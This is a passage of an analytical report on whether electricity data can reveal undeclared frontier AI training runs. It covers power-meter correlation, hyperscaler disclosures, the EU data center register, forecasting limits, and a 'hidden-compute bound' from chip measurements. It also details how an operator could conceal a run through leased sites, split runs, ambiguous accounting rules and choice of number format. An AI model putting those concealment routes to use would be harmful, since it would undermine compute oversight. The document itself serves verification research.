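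The third signal is correlation between power meters. Sites in a synchronous run compute and exchange results in the same cycle, which Dean says usually lasts at least a few seconds for a large model. Signals cross the 700 miles between Microsoft's two sites in roughly 6 milliseconds, so meters with synchronized clocks taking ten readings a second would record the cycles as almost simultaneous. One synchronous job can fill several data centers on the same grid, according to a paper Lockwood quotes on stabilizing the power of AI training. This supports the premise that power swings at separate sites can have a common source, though the paper is about grid stability.

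Operators already reduce these swings for that reason. Microsoft runs extra work on its chips when activity drops, has the GPUs enforce their own power limits and uses on-site energy storage to mask the remaining swings. These measures would make correlation harder to detect even if the operator had no intent to deceive. Asynchronous training would have no shared cycle. In Google DeepMind's test with two kinds of TPU, the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, so their cycles would have fallen out of sync within a few steps.

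The methods that weaken these signals still need a central program to keep track of the sites. In Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's system, that program records how many steps each group of chips has taken and how much data it has processed. The system can also log the order of events so that engineers can replay a run exactly. An operator that kept this log would have a record of which groups took part and when, even if no two of its power meters gave correlated readings.

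## What company reports and government registers disclose

Logs showing which groups of chips took part in a run are internal records, so outsiders have to rely on companies' annual sustainability reports and government statistics. These give electricity totals for companies, regions and some individual sites, but not for a single job or for training as a whole.

### What the four companies publish

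American companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose. E&E News' *AI's no-win choice* reports that the United States has no federal disclosure requirement, and Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports that the disclosures follow no common standard. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, told Axios that Meta was the most transparent of the four hyperscalers. He ranked Google and Microsoft roughly level in second place and Amazon last, partly because Amazon does not publish its electricity use.

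| | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electricity by place | Four world regions | Four world regions and 29 locations | 18 owned sites (2024) | None |
| Period covered | Calendar year | Year to June | Calendar year | Calendar year |
| Leased data centers | In the total, except for overhead such as cooling | In the total, but missing from the list of locations | One combined line | No electricity figure |
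| Outside assurance | Limited, including the regional figures | Limited for the total, none for regions or locations | Limited, for selected figures | Limited, for the renewable percentage only |
| Split by type of work | Data centers and offices | None | Data centers and offices | None |

The figures also arrive late. In July 2026, Microsoft released its data for the year to June 2025, so electricity that a run used in July 2024 first appeared in a public total two years later. Meta published its report on 2025 on November 19, 2026. Google was faster, and its accountants signed off on its 2025 figures in June 2026.

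Google must have much more detailed records than it publishes. It buys certificates that track clean energy by the hour, so that it can match generation with its own consumption in the same hour (S&P Global, 2026). This requires hourly consumption data, but the schedules Google published for 2025 contain only annual totals.

Ernst & Young's review gives Google's annual electricity consumption as 43,586,600 MWh, rounded to the nearest hundred. Rounding alone would not hide a run at the 10^26 threshold, which needs about 97,000 MWh. But another schedule in the same document lists 43,476,000 MWh of purchased electricity, which is 110,600 MWh lower because it excludes electricity generated on site. An analyst who compared one year's consumption with another year's purchases would introduce an error larger than the run.

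Microsoft and Google estimate some of the electricity in these totals. When Microsoft has no direct data for a data center, it multiplies the site's capacity in megawatts by a standard factor. When Google lacks data, it bases its estimate on floor area. Either method gives the same result whether the chips spent the year training a model or sitting idle, so an estimated figure provides no evidence about a training run. Microsoft does not identify which figures in its list of locations are estimates.

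### What the accountants check

Accounting firms review some of these numbers, but only to a standard called limited assurance. The accountants ask questions, look for implausible figures and test a selection, then state whether they found anything that would require a material change. They don't give an opinion that the figures are correct, as they would in a full examination. For part of Microsoft's data, Deloitte checked the arithmetic, compared figures with the underlying records or watched how staff collected them.

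Deloitte reviewed Microsoft's total for the latest year, but not the breakdown by region or location, or revisions to earlier years. Microsoft recalculates its past figures when its methods change significantly, so a verifier using the published history as a baseline would be relying partly on revisions that no accountant had checked.

Even a full examination would not address the verifier's question of whether the electricity total includes a hidden training run. The accountant checks whether the total agrees with the meters and invoices and covers the right buildings. The provider could report every megawatt-hour accurately and still conceal the run.

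### Microsoft's list of locations

Microsoft first published its electricity use by location in its 2026 data sheet, which lists 29 places where it owns data centers. Boydton, Virginia, used the most, 3,113,847 MWh in the year to June 2025, an average of 355 MW. De Vries-Gao called the site data a significant improvement in transparency.

| Location | Electricity | Average power | A 300 MW, 100-day run as a share of the year's electricity |
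|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 TWh | 355 MW | 23% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2.15 TWh | 246 MW | 33% |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 TWh | 164 MW | 50% |
| Quincy, Washington | 1.38 TWh | 158 MW | 52% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1.31 TWh | 149 MW | 55% |

A 300 MW run would equal 84% of Boydton's average power, so anyone watching a live meter there would notice it start. It would be much harder to find in the annual figure. If the run took place in the year to June 2025, that year's total of 3.11 TWh already includes the run's 0.72 TWh, and Microsoft has published no earlier figure for Boydton to compare it with.

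The next list will provide a comparison of limited use. If Boydton's electricity use grew by 24%, as Microsoft's total did in the latest year, it would rise by 0.75 TWh, almost exactly what the run would need. A reader who saw Boydton's use rise to about 3.85 TWh could not tell whether Microsoft had added servers as usual or had added only a frontier training run.

If the run used chips that were already serving users, the increase in electricity use would be even smaller. On the earlier assumptions, the run would add about 88 MW, or 0.21 TWh over 100 days, raising Boydton's annual total by 7%.

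Each location in the list is a metropolitan area or regional cluster, so one entry can combine several campuses. The list omits electricity used in commissioning (the testing of new equipment before it enters service) and locations that together account for less than 1% of the owned total.

New AI sites take a long time to appear on the list. Atlanta's entry is 11,718 MWh, an average of just 1.3 MW, because the reporting year ended five months before Microsoft announced its Fairwater site there. Fairwater's Wisconsin site is not listed.

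### What a longer history adds

Meta has published electricity use by site for several years, so its data can show how much a site's consumption normally changes. Consumption at Prineville, Meta's largest owned site, rose by 0.39 TWh in 2023 and 0.35 TWh in 2024. A 2025 frontier training run drawing 150 MW for 100 days would use 0.36 TWh, about as much as each of these ordinary increases.

A larger run would have been easier to detect. Between 2020 and 2024, the biggest one-year increase at any site Meta owned was 0.42 TWh, at Stanton Springs, Georgia, in 2022, when the site was new and still filling up. A 300 MW run on newly installed chips would have added 0.72 TWh. Meta's figures therefore show no sign of such a run at an owned site in those years, though a simultaneous fall in consumption for other work could have hidden one.

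Electricity use at the New Albany, Ohio, site fell 34% from 2023 to 2024, a drop of 0.27 TWh with no explanation in the table. If a new training run had started there as other work left, the run's electricity use would have partly offset the reduction.

Annual site data is best at revealing a training run where electricity use is otherwise steady. Forest City, North Carolina, used between 0.49 and 0.60 TWh in each of the five years. The extra 0.36 TWh from a 150 MW run would have raised its 2024 figure by two-thirds, much more than any recent change there. But a company would normally put a large run where it was already adding power and chips, and electricity use at those sites has been the least steady.

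For sites that generate their own power, a verifier would need figures for both fuel use and purchased electricity. According to Harder, Meta's 2026 report says the company may use gas plants where utilities can't deliver electricity fast enough. Ohio regulators have approved a 200 MW plant for Meta's data centers, and the research firm Cleanview has identified a 521 MW project under construction for Meta in Utah. Meta's only listed site in Utah, Eagle Mountain, averaged 127 MW in 2024. If Meta itself ran such a plant, part of the evidence could appear as fuel use instead of purchased electricity.

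### Water as a substitute for electricity data

Google publishes water use for individual sites, but not electricity use. Water use is a poor substitute for electricity use when comparing sites. Although most cooling needs rise with the electricity a site consumes, climate and cooling equipment affect water use far more than the amount of computing does. Microsoft's Phoenix data centers withdrew about 1.03 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, about 75 times the 0.014 liters its Dublin data centers withdrew.

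Comparing a site with its own past removes some of these differences, but water and electricity use are still only weakly related. Forest City's water withdrawals fell by 71% in 2024, while its electricity use rose by 6%. At Prineville, water withdrawals rose by 82% and electricity use by 26%. An analyst who estimated electricity use from water would have wrongly inferred a large decline at Forest City and greatly overestimated the growth at Prineville.

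The earlier estimate of Amazon's total electricity use was also based on water, because Ernst & Young's review covers a percentage rather than the total. The firm reviewed Amazon's calculation that renewable energy matched 100% of the electricity its operations consumed. Amazon calculates that percentage by dividing its renewable energy by its total electricity consumption, but it publishes neither number. The total can't be worked out from the percentage alone, which would still be 100% if Amazon doubled both its consumption and its renewable energy purchases.

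The review shows that Amazon has better data than it publishes, drawn mainly from meter readings and utility invoices for individual sites. Even if Amazon published its total electricity use, the figure would cover more than computing, because it also includes warehouses, offices, Whole Foods shops and charging points for delivery vans.

Estimates of electricity use based on water use are especially weak for tracking growth. The CSR Journal's *Amazon Says Its Data Centres Used Over 9 Billion Litres of Water* reports that water use at Amazon's data centers fell by 2% in 2025, and Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* reports a 20% improvement in water use per kilowatt-hour. These figures imply that electricity use rose by about 22% (0.98 ÷ 0.80 = 1.225), but New Energy World reported a 35% rise in electricity demand. If Amazon's data centers used 78 TWh in 2025, they used 64 TWh in 2024 by the first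 growth rate and 58 TWh by the second. The 6 TWh difference is enough to power eight 300 MW training runs of 100 days each.

### Leased buildings and rented machines

The 29 locations on Microsoft's list used 15.9 TWh, or 43% of the company's electricity. The remaining 21.1 TWh, an average of 2.4 GW, went mostly to leased data centers, and the rest to offices and the small items the list leaves out. Microsoft does not say where the leased data centers are. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) notes that leasing is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy.

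Its regional totals show how uneven the coverage is. Comparing them with the list gives the share of each region's electricity that Microsoft assigns to a named location:

| Region | Total electricity | At listed locations | Average power not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 TWh | 56% | 1,050 MW |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 36% | 730 MW |
| Asia, including the Pacific | 5.5 TWh | 13% | 550 MW |
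| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | 1% | 75 MW |

A verifier relying on the list would see more than half of Microsoft's North American electricity use but only about an eighth of its Asian use. The unlisted power in Asia alone would be enough for a 300 MW training run.

Meta reports the electricity use of all its leased data centers as a single total. They used 3.07 TWh in 2024, an average of 350 MW. That was 0.88 TWh more than in 2023, and the increase could have included an entire 300 MW run. The total also doubled in 2023, but some of that growth may have come from a change that year in how Meta accounts for overhead electricity at leased sites, meaning the power used for cooling, lighting and security.

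Google handles this overhead differently. In data centers where it rents space for its own machines, it counts the machines' electricity as its own consumption and puts the overhead in a separate category of indirect emissions. If a run drew 300 MW in a leased building with a PUE of 1.54, the industry average, Google would count 195 MW as its own and assign the other 105 MW to the indirect category. If Google owned the building, it would count all 300 MW as its own.

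When an AI developer rents the machines, an accounting rule determines whose electricity total includes the training run. All four hyperscalers use operational control, under which a company counts the electricity used by the assets it operates. Ernst & Young's review for Amazon defines operational control as having the authority to introduce and carry out operating policies.

Under the rule, which company counts a training run's electricity depends on the contract. If OpenAI rents accelerators that Microsoft operates, the electricity belongs in Microsoft's total, and it also counts toward a named location if Microsoft owns the data center rather than leasing it. If OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, which operates its own machines, the electricity belongs in CoreWeave's total, even if the model later runs on Microsoft's cloud. A developer that puts its own chips in someone else's building should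 count the electricity itself, but it isn't required to publish a report.

Operational control is less clear for dedicated clusters. A provider may own and repair the machines while the customer decides what runs on them and when. Both companies could reasonably claim operational control, or each could assign it to the other. In the second case, the run's electricity would be missing from both totals, and neither company would have broken the rule.

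A verifier checking a developer's declaration needs a list of every provider that supplied the developer with computing. Adding up the largest providers' published electricity totals would miss smaller providers and combine the developer's use with that of every other customer.

### The European Union's register

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators to report on each data center separately to governments, even if the company running it publishes nothing itself. The rule covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. Reports are due by May 15 each year and cover the previous calendar year. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 sets out the details.

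The 500 kW reporting threshold is low enough to cover any single site that could host a frontier training run. A 500 kW site could power roughly 500 H100s, which would need about 16 years at 40% utilization to do 10^26 operations.

Each report identifies the data center and gives 24 indicators, which fall into a few groups:

- **Size and energy:** installed computing power, floor area, total energy use and the energy used by computing equipment.
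- **Cooling and heat:** water use, temperature settings, refrigerants, local cooling needs and reused waste heat.
- **Electricity supply:** renewable energy by source, battery capacity and services provided to the grid.
- **Computing and traffic:** server and storage capacity, network bandwidth and the data sent and received.

An official who has figures for both total and computing energy can calculate a site's PUE instead of assuming it. Dividing the computing energy by the most the installed equipment could use in a year also shows how heavily the operator used that equipment. Suppose a site has 100 MW of installed computing equipment and runs it at 60% of capacity on average. If the operator used all of it for training at 85% of capacity for 100 days, the average for the year would rise to 67%. An official would see the increase, but a busier year for an ordinary service would produce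 the same figure.

The traffic figures could help reveal runs split between sites. In the earlier example of a model with 2 trillion parameters, each site sent an average of 6.4 trillion bits per second, or about 7 exabytes (7 billion gigabytes) over 100 days. That total would stand out at a site that had never sent so much before, provided the operator's count included private links between its own data centers.

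None of the indicators shows what the machines were doing. The figures for server capacity and energy use do not separate training from inference, and annual totals do not show when the work took place.

The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole, and the regulation keeps the indicators for individual data centers confidential. European authorities can see those indicators, so they could compare a site's current figures with its earlier ones. A researcher or a foreign verifier would have only the published totals and averages, unless the operator chose to disclose more.

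Some countries have better national figures. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes metered data center consumption by quarter. The total was about 7 TWh in 2024, so a 300 MW run lasting 100 days would be about a tenth of it. A run of that size lasting a full quarter would use about 0.66 TWh and raise that quarter's consumption by nearly 40%. A quarterly figure for a small country can therefore reveal more than a large company's annual total, although it would not show which operator was responsible.

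### US statistics and outside estimates

The US has no equivalent register. The Energy Information Administration collects data on utilities' electricity sales by type of customer, but it counts most data centers as commercial users, along with shops and offices. In early 2024 the agency tried to make cryptocurrency miners report their consumption in an emergency survey, but it dropped the survey after the industry sued. Boris Gamazaychikov, whose firm advises companies on AI's environmental impact, told Axios in July 2026 that he did not expect regulation soon and that pressure from business customers was more likely to bring disclosure.

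Researchers estimate the electricity use that reports and registers don't disclose. A Harvard-led study of 403 hyperscale sites in the US put their combined consumption at 82 TWh a year, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. That 31 TWh range is enough for 43 training runs that each draw 300 MW for 100 days, so checking whether the total seems too high would not reveal a single run.

The range extends roughly 19% either side of the central estimate. If the errors at 403 sites of similar size were independent, most of them would cancel in the sum, and the estimate for a typical site would have to be wrong by nearly 400% to leave that much uncertainty in the total. Errors that large are implausible, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from assumptions that affect all the sites together, such as how much of their capacity they use. Studying more sites would not reduce that kind of error, but meter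 readings from a sample of them would.

The central estimate averages 23 MW per site. A 300 MW run would be far too large for most sites, which suggests that using the public figures to rule out sites is more practical than looking for small excesses in large totals.

### Ruling out locations

A 300 MW run lasting 100 days uses 0.72 TWh, so a location that used less than that in a year can't have hosted the whole run within that year. This test requires no baseline or assumption about growth.

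Nine of Microsoft's 29 locations used more than 0.72 TWh in the year to June 2025. The other 20 are ruled out, including Gävle and Sandviken in Sweden, which fell just short at 0.70 TWh. Latin America is also ruled out, because Microsoft used only 0.66 TWh across the whole region. But together these places account for only about 8% of Microsoft's electricity, so the run could still be anywhere in the remaining 92%.

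The same test on Google's regional totals excludes only Latin America, which accounts for 1.5% of the company's electricity. The test can't exclude anything for Amazon because there are no electricity figures to use.

Smaller or divided runs are harder to exclude. A run at the 10^26 threshold needs 0.097 TWh and would fit at 14 of Microsoft's locations. A 300 MW run split evenly across the end of June would add 0.36 TWh to each fiscal year's figures, and 11 locations are large enough for that. If the operator instead divided the same run among ten sites, each would need 0.072 TWh.

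A verifier can set aside the locations that are too small and ask for monthly or hourly readings from the other nine, along with a list of the leased sites missing from the table. Amazon's invoices and Google's hourly matching suggest that the companies already keep much of this data. The readings would show when consumption changed and at which site, but the verifier would still have to find out what computing the electricity was used for.

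## How much hidden computing an energy total can rule out

A verifier with electricity readings from every site, including the leased ones, could calculate an accurate total. To find a hidden run in that total, it would also have to estimate how much electricity the fleet would have used without the run, and how much computation any excess could have powered. Better data improves the estimate of electricity use without the run, but the estimate of computation stays uncertain even with a perfect meter, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies.

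### Prediction error in a growing fleet

An honest provider's electricity use will still differ from a verifier's prediction, so the verifier has to decide how large an excess to investigate. Suppose its prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of years without a hidden run, it should investigate any excess above 1.64σ. A run of exactly that size would trigger an investigation only half the time, because the prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. A run would have to use twice as much energy, about 3.3σ, for the verifier to catch it 95% of the time.

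Google used 43.6 TWh in 2025, so each percentage point of error in forecasting its 2026 growth equals 0.44 TWh. The table shows how accurate the forecast would have to be.

| Run | Energy | Largest σ that allows detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.097 TWh | 0.07 percentage points of growth |
| 150 MW for 100 days | 0.36 TWh | 0.25 points |
| 300 MW for 100 days | 0.72 TWh | 0.5 points |
| 1 GW for 100 days | 2.4 TWh | 1.7 points |

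A verifier who knew only that the fleet would grow by 25% to 40% could detect only much larger runs. Those growth rates give totals of 54.5 and 61.0 TWh, and the 6.5 TWh between them is enough for nine 300 MW runs. If every rate in that range were equally likely, the smallest run the verifier could detect on the same terms would use 5.9 TWh, or about 2.5 GW for 100 days.

Past growth doesn't narrow the range much. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* reports that Google's electricity use rose by 17% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) gives 37% for 2025. A forecast that repeated the previous year's growth rate would have been 0.73 TWh too high for Microsoft's latest total and about 3 TWh too low for Google's, an error roughly four times the energy of a 300 MW run.

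Models of individual buildings are more accurate. Energy-efficiency programs have a similar problem, except that they look for a small saving in a building's metered total rather than a small addition. Analysts use the weather and the building's working hours to predict what it would have used without the efficiency measures, then compare the prediction with the meter. A common rule of thumb is that a change must exceed 10% of the building's consumption to show up in monthly data, or 5% in more frequent data. Kelly and Sinnamon, writing in M&V Focus (2020), tested daily and hourly models on 192 non-residential sites and could detect savings as small as about 3%.

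A 300 MW run lasting 100 days would use about 20% of the annual electricity of a site averaging 400 MW, far above that limit. If the run were split evenly across ten such sites, it would use about 2% of each site's annual electricity, which is below the limit.

Even 3% is probably optimistic for an AI campus, because those models need a stable building. *Site-Level NMEC Technical Guidance* (Granderson, Gruendling et al., 2019), which advises California's efficiency programs on such models, suggests that analysts may drop a building if an unusual event seems to affect more than a quarter of its data. A campus that installs servers every month would rarely qualify. The guidance also accepts models with an average error of up to 0.5%. On Google's total, that error alone is 0.22 TWh, more than twice what a run at the 10^26 threshold needs.

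In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) forecast the power use of a 448-GPU cluster as ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes. After the cluster's level of use changed, the ranges contained only 63.4%. Adjusting them as new readings came in raised this to 87.3%. Such adjustments are useful to a grid operator, but a verifier who made them would risk making a hidden run part of the baseline.

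### Searching for Gemini 1.0 in power-plant data

In *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, a Columbia University thesis, Choi (2026) used no electricity data from Google. Choi instead looked for signs of Gemini 1.0's training in the emissions of power plants near Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa. If training raised the data center's demand, nearby plants should have burned more fuel.

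Google has not published the dates of the run, so Choi inferred a window of May to August 2023 from company statements and press reports. Choi then had to decide which plants supply the area. Wholesale electricity prices vary from place to place when transmission lines are congested, and Choi counted a plant as electrically close if its congestion prices had moved with those of the local grid zone before the run. Three coal plants and five gas plants qualified.

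Using a method called synthetic difference-in-differences, Choi then built a comparison group from distant plants, weighting them so that their combined emissions tracked those of the close plants from January 2022 to April 2023. Any gap that opened between the two groups after April 2023 is the estimated effect of training.

In June 2023, carbon dioxide emissions from the three coal plants were about two and a half times the expected level. The estimates for the other three months were almost as high, but only June's was statistically significant at the 5% level. Measured in tons, the excess was about 105,000 metric tons per plant in June and 160,000 in July, both significant only at the 10% level. The gas plants' carbon dioxide emissions did not rise significantly, but the plants shifted some of their output toward the night, as a constant new load might require.

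The three coal plants' combined excess emissions in July, 479,000 tons, are too large for training to explain. Before the run, the plants emitted about 0.91 tons per megawatt-hour, so the excess corresponds to about 700 MW of continuous generation. Choi considers 100 to 300 MW plausible for the whole data center.

The same method gives an even less plausible result in Mayes County, Oklahoma, where Google probably trained its earlier GLaM and PaLM models in the winter of 2021–22. Two coal plants there emitted an extra 302,000 tons in November 2021, equivalent to about 420 MW. The cluster Google later announced there had about 9,000 TPUs. If training caused the increase, each chip would have drawn 47 kW, over thirty times the 1.4 kW assumed earlier for an H100 and its share of the cooling.

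The results also depend on the method. For Oklahoma, only December passes the 5% test when Choi measures emissions on a logarithmic scale. In tons, November, January and February pass and December does not. *Hidden Environmental Footprints of AI Training* (Choi, 2025), an earlier version of the Iowa study, used a simpler measure of electrical closeness that counted no coal plant as close, and found the increase in gas plants instead. Choi acknowledged then that the close and distant plants had not followed ideal parallel trends before May 2023.

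Other loads in Iowa were changing at the same time. Air conditioning raises demand in summer, cryptocurrency mines in the region had passed 75 MW by the end of 2023, and Meta and Microsoft were expanding. Choi argues that these loads were too small, too late or too far away to explain the increase. But the price zone covers a utility's whole territory in Iowa and South Dakota, and coal plants can also burn more when other plants produce less. The group has only three coal plants, so an unusual summer at one would shift the average.

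A verifier looking for an undeclared run would have a harder task than Choi, who started with a likely site and likely dates. Testing each of Microsoft's 29 listed locations in every month of a year would take 348 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 17 would appear to show a run even if there were none.

### Why equal energy can mean different amounts of computation

Even if a verifier could remove all of this prediction error and knew exactly how much energy a set of chips had used, it would still have to estimate how much computing they had done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes energy monitoring as a way to detect large GPU clusters and convert their consumption into approximate FLOP. That conversion needs a figure for energy per operation, which isn't fixed for a given chip.

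In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues write a chip's power as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it is computing, plus the power used for cooling and data transfer. A meter records only total power, which can be the same for a chip doing a few energy-intensive operations as for one doing many operations that each use little energy.

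An operation uses energy mainly because transistors switch on and off, and the amount of switching depends on the work. In one team's tests on an NVIDIA A100, number format mattered most, with energy per operation varying by a factor of 13.5 between the longest and shortest formats. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of about 1.9, because some values make more transistors switch. Where the chip kept its data changed it by only 4%, though the team expects a larger effect in jobs that use memory heavily. Voltage, which changes with the chip's clock speed, probably adds a factor of about 1.5, but the team estimated that from device physics because it couldn't control the clock.

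Across all the combinations tested, the A100 used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. The energy per operation of an honest operator's chips varies for the same reasons.

### The hidden-compute bound

Kimpson and colleagues quantify this uncertainty with β, the hidden-compute bound. It is the most undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the chip could have done hidden work equal to up to half of that full-speed computation, and the verifier could not tell from the energy reading.

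The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but not how much energy each one took. It can object only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could possibly have needed. If the declared work actually needed less than that maximum, the difference could have powered hidden work. Dividing the difference by the lowest possible energy per hidden operation, and then by the chip's capacity, gives:

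β = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ c_low + b

Hidden work also needs time on the chip, which sets a second limit:

β = (1 − h) × γ

The bound is whichever of the two is smaller.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Utilization: declared operations ÷ the most the chip could do in the period | 0.42 in the worst case |
| r_high, r_low | Highest and lowest energy per operation for the declared work | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
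| c_low | Lowest energy per operation for hidden work | 0.51 picojoules |
| b | Uncertainty in the overhead, converted into hidden operations as a fraction of capacity | 0.26 |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden work's number format ÷ peak speed in the declared format | 2 |

These values assume declared work in a 16-bit format, in which an A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second. At 42% utilization, it does 131 trillion declared operations a second, which could take 144 to 287 W, a range of 143 W. Uncertainty in the overhead adds 41 W, bringing the total uncertainty to 184 W. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 W could power 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

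The time limit gives the same answer. The declared work needs at least 42% of the chip's time, leaving at most 58%. The chip runs twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so β can be at most 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden operations may use a faster format than the declared ones.

β is highest at 42% utilization, where the two limits are equal. At 10% utilization, there is little declared work to obscure other computing, and the energy limit holds β to 0.47. At 90%, the chip has little time left for hidden work, and β is 0.2. Large training runs often have a utilization of around 40%, so an ordinary declared run is close to the worst case for a verifier.

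### How large β is in practice

The worst-case β of 1.16 is deliberately cautious. It combines the highest and lowest values of each quantity as if they could all occur together, and assumes that hidden work runs at the chip's published peak speed. With the speeds the team reached, β would be 0.91. If the hidden work had to use a 16-bit format, which Kimpson and colleagues consider much more likely for training a frontier model, β would be 0.66.

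The team also ran hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity on a second A100, and the total energy still passed the verifier's test. The true worst case therefore lies between 41% and 116% of capacity. Even 41% is about as much computation as a well-run training job gets from a chip.

All these figures depend on the assumptions that the operator cannot falsify the meter's readings and that the meter is perfectly accurate. The team justifies the second assumption by arguing that random noise averages out over time.

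The second assumption is that the declared work really ran. Energy data can't confirm this, so the verifier needs another method. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. If a hyperscaler declared a week of inference that never happened and trained a model instead, β would not limit the hidden training at all.

With more information about the work, the verifier can lower β. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it.

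| Added condition | β |
|---|---|
| Meter reading, with the declared number format checked | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles the language-model computations the team measured | 0.071 |
| Chip was in use throughout, which narrows the overhead range | 0.059 |

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy per operation directly. But the result applies to the operator's chip only if the verifier knows the clock speed that chip ran at. Without that information, β stays at about 1. Nobody yet has a deployable way to check the clock speed independently, though Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

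The verifier's chips also have to use about as much energy per operation as the operator's. The β of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which is reasonable for identical chips because measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between different manufacturers' hardware, would raise β to 0.54.

The last two rows are assumptions about what the operator did, not checks a verifier can carry out. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the laboratory multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing. When the team ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much, so the same unexplained energy would power a fifth as many operations. This correction is sensible, but the figure comes from two configurations of one small model, and the team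 does not claim that all useful work takes that much energy.

By the final row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly on site, β would fall to about 0.03.

### From one chip to a fleet

Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and did not give a bound for a whole facility, so applying their bound to a hyperscaler is an extrapolation. If a run uses a share s of the fleet's accelerator capacity, an energy total can rule it out only if β is less than s.

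Both numbers are fractions of peak capacity, so s is smaller than the run's share of the chips. A 150 MW run would have taken about 10% of Google's AI power in 2025, using the earlier central estimate of 1.5 GW. At 40% utilization, it would have used 4% of the accelerators' peak capacity. The next table shows the same calculation for other runs, each lasting 100 days.

| Run | s over the 100 days | s over a full year |
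|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (40 MW) | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 150 MW | 4% | 1.1% |
| 300 MW | 8% | 2.2% |
| 1 GW | 26% | 7% |

A β of 1.16, 0.41 or 0.34 would rule out none of these runs. With every condition met, a β of 0.059 would rule out the 300 MW run if the verifier had an energy total for the same 100 days. With only an annual total, the same β would rule out only the 1 GW run. If the fleet consisted of chips like the H100, 5.9% of its capacity over 100 days would be about 5.5 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training.

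Whether the A100 values of β apply to a fleet depends partly on how similar its chips are. If the chips were all identical and used one declared number format, the same formula would apply, with h as the fleet's average utilization, because unexplained energy and free time can both be summed across chips.

However, having more chips does not make β smaller. Random errors partly cancel when a verifier adds up figures for a million chips, as forecasting errors can across ten sites. But the variation behind β isn't random, because the operator chooses the work, the number format and the clock speed, and can make the same choice on every chip.

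Real fleets are less uniform, and several of the differences make β larger. A hyperscaler has several generations of accelerators that use different amounts of energy per operation, and the operator chooses which of them do the declared work. A meter at the site boundary also records cooling and ordinary servers, which count as overhead. On the same estimate, everything other than AI drew about 3.5 GW of Google's 5 GW. A 1% uncertainty in that load is 35 MW, nearly as much as a 100-day run at the 10^26 threshold would draw. Separate meters on the accelerator halls would remove most of this problem.

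Other differences would help the verifier. Frontier training needs chips that communicate quickly, so spare moments scattered across a million accelerators are less useful for training than the formula assumes. The bound also uses only total energy, and Kimpson and colleagues expect a verifier could narrow it by accounting for how quickly a chip's power can change. The timing of the readings can also help a verifier identify what kind of work was running, even when the total can't show how much.

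## Finding the rhythm of training in a facility's power

A training run's power rises and falls roughly once a second, a cycle called the iteration cadence. An energy total doesn't show this cycle, but a verifier with a fast meter can search for it without predicting how much electricity the site should have used.

### Why the swings are so large

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains the cause of the power swings these companies have to manage. A GPU can draw close to its maximum sustained power while it computes and close to its idle power while it exchanges results. Every chip in the job changes phase at the same time, so the swing grows in proportion to the number of chips.

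When chips do unrelated work, the swings in their power use partly cancel out, because one chip's peak often coincides with another's dip. Suppose the power of each of 100,000 accelerators varies by 300 W. The total varies by 30 MW if they all rise and fall together, but typically by only 300 W × √100,000, or about 0.1 MW, if they vary independently.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3.1, describes instant changes in power use "on the order of tens of megawatts" when tens of thousands of GPUs raised or lowered their power together. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) quotes that passage and puts the cluster at 24,000 H100s, with 30 MW of computing equipment. A change of tens of megawatts would therefore have been most of the load. But Meta's figure also covers pauses to save the model and the start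 or end of the whole job, so it doesn't measure the regular cycle.

Choukse and colleagues published production data that is closer to what a verifier needs. They recorded GPU power during a large training job on H100 racks and found that the variation was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Cycles last from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job.

### What grid instruments record

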